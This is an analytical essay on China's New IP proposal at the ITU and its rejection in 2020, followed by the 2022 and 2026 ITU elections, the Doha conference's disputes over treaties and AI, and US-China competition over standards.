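Most people who heard of New IP heard that it would let governments cut off their critics. That claim came from a Financial Times article of 27 March 2020, Murgia and Gross's *Inside China's controversial mission to reinvent the internet*. The article drew on leaked ITU documents and interviews to report that the Chinese plan could build centralised control into the network itself. Courrier International's *Quand Internet sera chinois* (2020), a partial French translation, cites people who had attended ITU meetings as saying that Saudi Arabia, Iran and Russia had supported earlier Chinese proposals for alternative networks. The most widely repeated detail was a "shut up command", which Engadget's *China, Huawei propose internet protocol with a built-in killswitch* (2020) reported would allow a central part of the network to cut off data to or from an address.

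Huawei's slides partly support this. Their diagram of the security system, drawn five months before the article, includes a "Shutoff Protocol" between the sender's network and the receiver's. It appears alongside the claim that the design is immune to floods of malicious traffic, so it was probably meant to let a network under attack have the source cut off. The slides do not give a government or central authority power to use it. They also criticise today's security for relying on centralised nodes and propose decentralised keys instead.

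The slides give more support to a worry about identification. Jiang wanted the network to apply security policies and levels of service "based on user identity", and listed "auditable" addresses among the core technologies. Encryption would hide the identifiers from outsiders, but whoever manages them could presumably link traffic to a person. In a country where the state controls the operators, the state would manage them. Mobile operators can already link traffic to their own customers, but New IP would make this a standard function of the network everywhere.

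The best evidence for central control is *Do We Need a New IP?*, which Hogewoning wrote for the RIPE NCC, the registry that distributes IP addresses in Europe and the Middle East. Hogewoning had followed the presentations and reported that staff of Huawei and its research arm, Futurewei, had said several times that they saw New IP as a chance to make Internet governance top-down. In the network they described, central authorities would control access and could instruct equipment below them to block a particular flow of data. Hogewoning opposed the proposal, and the RIPE NCC had formally objected to it, but his account goes further than the slides and fits C83's phrase about top-down design.

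Huawei denied any political purpose. Its rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, called New IP "a purely technical subject", according to CnTechPost's *Huawei rotating chairman* (2020). He said he had chosen the name himself, after 5G's "New Radio", and that experts from Italy, Britain, Canada and other countries were taking part in the research. Huawei also told the Financial Times that it had not planned any particular governance model. This denial is hard to reconcile with a document co-signed by a ministry that asked a UN agency to take over the design of the network.

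Others thought the alarm was overblown. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, called the reporting "distorted and inaccurate" in *About That Chinese Reinvention of the Internet* (2020). It argued that there was no specification to judge, that a replacement for IP would take decades to spread, and that the world's governments would never agree on who should control a central off switch. It also observed that states could already censor, monitor and shut down the Internet with little trouble under the existing standards, and that any of the Internet's 60,000 operators could already block an address.

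Those are good reasons not to treat New IP as an imminent threat. But the group missed C83, a formal request with a government's name on it, when it described the proposal as a white paper about 2030 that Huawei had been presenting since 2018. A switch could also be useful to one government on its own territory without worldwide agreement.

### The December 2020 decision

Opposition inside the ITU began before newspapers covered the proposal. Wouters reports that at TSAG's meeting in February 2020, Dutch and British Internet registries argued that the relevant work was already under way at the IETF and its research counterpart. In July, at meetings of Study Groups 11 and 13, Huawei dropped the name New IP and called the proposal "Future Vertical Communication Networks" (a vertical network is one built for a single industry). Badran (2022) notes in *Internet Evolution Approaches at ITU-T*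 that the text of the proposed Questions did not change.

Britain, the EU and its member states said they saw no evidence that the existing standards bodies had failed. They feared that New IP would split the global Internet into locally controlled networks. European phone companies also objected, which was probably more awkward for Huawei because phone companies buy network equipment. Their association, ETNO (2020), accepted that existing networks could hardly meet some needs of virtual reality, and that some of the requirements still had to be defined. But it opposed New IP, partly because its members might have to replace equipment before recovering its cost.

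The decisive debate took place in Study Group 13, the committee for future networks. Around 100 Chinese participants attended a special session on 11 December 2020, and Burundi spoke in favour of the proposals on behalf of ten African countries. Every EU member state, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan opposed them. A new Question needs consensus, however many participants support it, and the group's next plenary found that there was none. Study Groups 11 and 13 decided not to take up any Questions related to New IP and to stop discussing it at least until the next WTSA, which the pandemic had already delayed and which eventually met in March 2022.

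The supporters had also not established that anyone needed the new protocol. An ITU-T focus group on networks for 2030, which Huawei led, could have done this, but C83 arrived nine months before the group finished. The group's reports, published in June 2020, contained only what Badran calls a "very high-level" analysis of the gaps in existing technology. He says the group had not formally approached the IETF or any other standards body.

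### New names for old ideas

Similar proposals appeared within months. In March 2021 Study Group 13 received one for "polymorphic networking", a possible architecture for 6G that would support many types of addressing and routing at once, and another for "immersive real-time communications", including holographic conferences. In September, Study Group 17, which deals with security, received a proposal on deterministic communication over 5G and later networks. The Internet Society counts all three as elements of New IP. The polymorphic proposal fits that description best because, like New IP, it would change how networks address and route data, whereas holographic conferences could be studied without changing IP.

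The March 2022 WTSA left only traces of New IP. Badran points to the words "intrinsic security" in connection with Resolution 50, on cybersecurity, and a mention of the 2030 focus group in connection with Resolution 92, on mobile networks. Neither is a mandate to redesign IP. At the ITU's development conference that June, the subject was training in "IPv6+", a set of extensions to IPv6 that Huawei promotes. Slashdot's *China Rebrands Proposal on Internet Governance, Targeting Developing Countries*, a repost of a Euractiv report from the same month, describes China repackaging its vision of the Internet for poorer regions. If this was New IP again, it was much more modest, because it started from the IETF's own protocol.

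In October 2022, Study Group 5 received a proposal for a new Question on environmentally sustainable networks, which included a plan to reduce the number of network layers. Badran's list ends there, two years before the 2024 WTSA, so it does not cover whether any of these proposals later became Recommendations.

Some of the ideas reached the IETF, whose participants received several drafts from July 2020 onwards on flexible addresses and new ways of forwarding packets. One of these, "Flexible IP", was intended as a standard. A side meeting in November 2021 discussed gaps in Internet addressing but produced no concrete proposal.

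## The 2022 election and American leadership since (2021–2026)

The United States began campaigning for the ITU's top post in March 2021, as parts of New IP returned to Study Group 13 under other names. Zhao had to leave at the end of 2022 after the maximum two terms. On 31 March, 18 months before the vote, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that Washington would back Doreen Bogdan-Martin. In *U.S. Support for ITU Secretary General Candidacy of Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2021), he presented her as a widely admired expert with 28 years at the agency and did not name China in his opening case for her.

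### The campaign and the Bucharest vote

Washington think tanks were blunter about why an early start mattered. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) warned in *How to Win at the International Telecommunication Union* that poor organisation had already lost the United States influential UN posts, citing the 2019 election at the Food and Agriculture Organization. It described Zhao as well known for favouring Chinese firms. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2021) called for a properly funded campaign and for agreeing with allies on candidates for the other senior posts. CSIS's *The Upcoming ITU Election* likewise argued for contesting the four other elected posts. This was sound advice, since one of them is the TSB Director, the official closest to the draft standards.

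The State and Commerce departments led the public campaign. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo endorsed Bogdan-Martin in her department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina M. Raimondo*, and the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) lists Blinken and Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the ambassador to the UN, among those who lobbied for her. *ITU Election is Partial Victory for the U.S. in Global Contest* (2022), by the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group, adds industry associations and European governments to the list. Nine days before the vote, President Biden asked every UN member to vote for her in *Statement by President Joe Biden on the ITU Secretary-General Candidacy* (2022). He talked about connecting schools, digital tools for women and girls, and the 2.9 billion people who had no Internet access. He was appealing to poorer countries, which have most of the votes.

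Bogdan-Martin had been an American official for only four years, at the Commerce Department from 1989 to 1993, and had spent the rest of her career at the ITU. According to her curriculum vitae in ITU's *Candidacy for the post of Secretary-General* (2025), she ran strategic planning and membership for the Secretary-General, with a staff of 80, from 2008 to 2018. She therefore worked directly under Zhao during his first term, before the member states elected her to head the Development Bureau, the secretariat of ITU-D. Her slogan, in ITU's *Candidacy for the post of Secretary-General* (2021), was "A trusted, connected digital future for all".

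Her only opponent was Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy communications minister. According to Capacity Media's *US versus Russia in competition for next ITU head*, he later became president of the mobile operator VimpelCom and had also worked for Ericsson, Nokia and Huawei. He campaigned for what 6GWorld's *Elections completed for ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* calls a "human-centric" Internet. PISM says he also tried to exploit resentment of the United States. This approach had worked for Russia until the invasion of Ukraine, helping it persuade about half of the ITU's members to criticise the existing Internet model, partly as an American imposition.

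China put up no candidate for the post. In their joint statement of 4 February 2022, China and Russia had called for the ITU to have a greater part in Internet governance. This put China closer to Ismailov's government than to Bogdan-Martin's on policy, but the statement was not an endorsement of a candidate, and the ballot was secret.

Bogdan-Martin won on 29 September 2022 by 139 votes to 25. ITU (2022) counted 172 states present and voting and a required majority of 83. The two candidates received 164 votes in total, and 83 is just over half of that, so the other eight states must have abstained or spoiled their papers. Another 21 of the 193 members at the time did not vote at all, which gives the 29 absentees and abstainers that ASG mentions. The previous contested election, in 2006, was much closer, with Mali's candidate beating Germany's by 95 to 60, as The Record's *US candidate defeats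 Russian rival to head UN tech agency* (2022) notes.

Before the vote, the same outlet had written in *The future of the internet is up for vote at the U.N* that delegates would decide whether states or a wider group of stakeholders controlled the Internet. The result can't be read as a clear decision on that question. The war in Ukraine was seven months old, and Reuters described the election as a test of how many countries still sided with Russia. PISM attributes Ismailov's defeat to the war, to Russian restrictions on the Internet and to the destruction of Ukrainian infrastructure. ASG also thought that Russia's isolation explained the margin, and that the dispute over Internet governance was far from settled. A Chinese engineer with Zhao's experience might have won many more votes than Ismailov's 25. Zhao welcomed the result as "a new beginning for ITU" in a tweet that Communications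 Daily's *American Bogdan-Martin Elected as First Woman to Lead ITU* (2022) reproduces.

### Bogdan-Martin's first term

Most of the changes since January 2023 concern how the ITU runs itself. Bogdan-Martin's 2025 candidacy document credits her with an oversight unit that evaluates the agency's work, an ombudsman function, a compliance dashboard, an ethics charter and the return of timely external audits. Ambassadors now get regular briefings, and Council members information sessions between meetings. She also started a programme for young professionals, regular all-staff meetings and new staff training. These are a candidate's claims about her own record, but governments could easily check some of them, such as whether the ombudsman function exists.

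In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Fiona Alexander (2026), a former American official who managed the end of US oversight of ICANN, adds a budget surplus to the list. She attributes it to tighter spending controls and savings from using AI in translation, but gives no figure. Transparency has improved less evenly than the candidacy document suggests. In a 2026 ITU Council paper, two councillors asked the secretariat to support the group that oversees money and staffing more actively. One of them complained that work on estimating the cost of proposals had stalled because documents were not provided on time, not because states disagreed.

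The largest figure in her record is the money promised through Partner2Connect, an ITU scheme that collects pledges from governments and companies to connect people. The pledges stood at more than $80 billion when she applied for a second term and passed $100 billion in July 2026, according to Compare the Cloud's *Geneva Digital Week closes with a new global AI governance body* (2026). By then about 2.2 billion people were still offline, down from the 2.9 billion Biden had mentioned. The scheme's contribution to that fall is hard to estimate, because pledged networks may not be finished and a phone company may pledge what it planned to build anyway.

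AI was the other theme of the term. ITU's AI work is based on Resolution 214, which the 2022 conference adopted after proposals from the United States and Canada and from European governments. The secretariat divides this work into solutions, skills, and standards and policy, and in 2026 it asked for more money for it (ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*). ITU's annual AI for Good summit and a parallel forum on digital development drew more than 12,000 people from 177 countries in July 2026, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). There ITU announced a Focus Group on agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to work out who should be accountable for such agents over their lifecycle. A Focus Group cannot approve a Recommendation, so it passes its reports to a Study Group, where the usual rules apply.

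### China and AI standards since 2023

China's part in that drafting did not shrink under an American Secretary-General. The work item on video surveillance with foundation models dates from her term, and Chinese engineers have also begun working on AI safety. A common proposal from the Asia-Pacific Telecommunity (APT), the region's intergovernmental telecommunications body, would create a new ITU-T resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in telecommunications. APT's *New Res (AI)* lists Yuan Zhang of China Telecom, a former editor of the facial recognition draft, as its lead contact, with helpers from India, Malaysia and Iran.

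A Chinese delegate, Zhu Keer, also chaired the region's preparations for the 2026 Plenipotentiary Conference, and her vice-chairs came from India, Japan, Thailand and Viet Nam (APT). Japan and India have disputes with China, but they sat on the same committee and negotiated common texts. Such posts carry no extra vote, but they let the holder see every regional proposal early and shape the compromises.

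The Trump administration raised the facial recognition issue again in its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. The plan lists the ITU among the international bodies that have proposed AI governance frameworks or strategies. It says that too many of these efforts favour burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

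China Telecom did try, but its draft never became a Recommendation, and the United States was among the states that refused it. The passage is more accurate as a warning about surveillance standards in general, because Chinese companies won approval for several of those, including the 2022 standard for surveillance cameras. The plan's remedy was for the State and Commerce departments to use America's position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote its own approach to AI and counter authoritarian influence.

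### The Doha conference

In November 2025 the Trump administration nominated Bogdan-Martin for a second term, with a letter from Secretary of State Marco Rubio. It backed her even though it distrusted much of the UN's work on AI. When the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against (Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*).

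The conference met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Gulf Times' *ITU Secretary-General reelected for second term* (2026). The required majority was again 83, just over half of 164, so the other nine papers were probably abstentions or invalid. The result is weak evidence of her support because she had no opponent, and Zhao, also unopposed, had done even better in 2018. Her second term runs to the end of 2030, and she cannot serve a third.

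Alexander is nearly right that the elections left "democratic nations in control of ITU leadership". Seizo Onoe of Japan remains head of the standardization secretariat, Eric Fournier of France takes over the radio bureau, and Nele Leosk of Estonia unseated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe at the Development Bureau. The exception is the new Deputy Secretary-General, Adel Darwish, who comes from Bahrain, a monarchy. No African holds any of the five posts, which may matter to African states, whose votes the United States and China both want.

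China and the United States both kept their seats on the 48-member Council, where China has served since 1972. Both also won seats on the Radio Regulations Board, whose 12 experts interpret the rules for radio spectrum and help settle disputes over interference between countries. China's member is Cheng Jianjun, a board director of the state company National Data Group. Cheng is now vice-chair and is due to become chair in 2027, according to *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026), a report on the vote by China's state news agency, Xinhua. The Board has no part in ITU-T's standards, but its decisions can be worth a great deal to satellite operators.

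### The treaty dispute and the AI resolution

The most contentious Internet question at Doha concerned the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty on telephone and data services that cross borders. Governments last revised it in Dubai in 2012. The United States and many European countries refused to sign the new version, partly because of provisions that touched on the Internet, and since then some states have followed the 2012 text and others the 1988 text. Resolution 146, which sets out how the ITU reviews the treaty, attracts much attention because reopening the treaty could give governments a binding text on matters that the IETF and ICANN now handle.

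After an expert group finished a review, some governments wanted new treaty negotiations and others wanted to end the reviews altogether. A group of African countries filed an amendment on 7 November, two days before the Doha conference opened, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. In June, the EU had decided to oppose a new treaty conference and any substantive revision, and to support keeping the ITU within its mandate (Council of the EU's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026)). The first item in the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) is "no change" to the ITU's Constitution and Convention.

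China's own filing, on 29 October, was narrower. It proposed changes to Resolution 133, which covers the role of governments in managing domain names in scripts such as Chinese or Arabic. According to CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference*, the public register does not show whether China wanted to expand or reduce that role. The Asia-Pacific group, under Zhu, filed amendments on promoting IPv6 and on the ITU's part in the UN's digital development process.

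The ITU has not made public how governments settled Resolution 146. Its closing announcement omits the outcome, and CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that only authorised ITU users can open the provisional Final Acts, the conference's collected decisions. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts. The other 21 may have objected to something, or their delegates may have lacked the authority to sign or left early.

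The United States had proposed major changes to Resolution 214, the ITU's resolution on artificial intelligence, which it had helped to write four years earlier. Its proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. The telecommunications lawyer and engineer Anthony Rutkowski drew attention to the proposal a week before the conference, in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. He describes the five rival proposals, including a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam, as modest.

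Under the announced outcome, the ITU will continue to work on AI standards. According to the summary reproduced in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026), delegates agreed to promote secure and interoperable AI, to support international AI standards that make networks more efficient and resilient, and to help developing countries build skills. The item still uses the term "artificial intelligence" but does not mention governance, regulation or ethics. The omission could reflect a concession to the Americans or only the brevity of a press release.

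### How to deal with China at the ITU

CSIS and FDD both wanted the United States to compete for posts, and the Action Plan extended this to standards. The approach has had clear successes in elections, but the officials who win these posts serve the ITU's members and do not take orders from their home governments. In her candidacy document, which Washington submitted, Bogdan-Martin promises to make the ITU a "global hub" for cooperation on emerging technology and to lead dialogues on AI. A year later, her government tried to forbid much of that work. Contesting draft standards has a more direct effect, but it requires people to read the drafts, and a foreign ministry that will spend 18 months on an election may not pay an engineer to attend seven years of meetings on vehicle recognition.

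Arielle Roth, who heads the US agency for telecommunications policy, wants to limit what the ITU does. In February 2026 she promised to fight any move to make it an Internet regulator, while backing Bogdan-Martin's re-election (Convergencia Latina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026)). The Internet Society also wants Internet architecture and identifiers left to the bodies that handle them now. This is persuasive for core protocols, because the IETF already develops them. It is harder to keep AI out of the ITU, because many poorer countries have no comparable seat elsewhere, and a surveillance standard can go ahead as a technical text even if the word "governance" is banned. The American amendment might even have made such standards worse, because a group barred from supporting work on AI ethics or regulation would find it harder to add the privacy safeguards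 that the facial recognition draft lacked.

The Chinese government presents itself as the advocate of cooperation. In its report on the Doha vote, Xinhua promises an "open and inclusive" system of standards, and Zhu and Cheng hold posts that require them to work with other countries. There is a practical case for accepting the offer, since radio signals and network faults cross borders, and India, Japan and Malaysia evidently find joint work with China worthwhile. But in the same report, Xinhua says with pride that China has led the writing of international standards in several key fields. The facial recognition draft was also on the fast route at first, as a technical text, until other governments objected. Working with Chinese engineers is safest where states can still refuse the result. The foundation-model item is on the slow route, so a European or American expert could help write it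 and every government would keep its veto.
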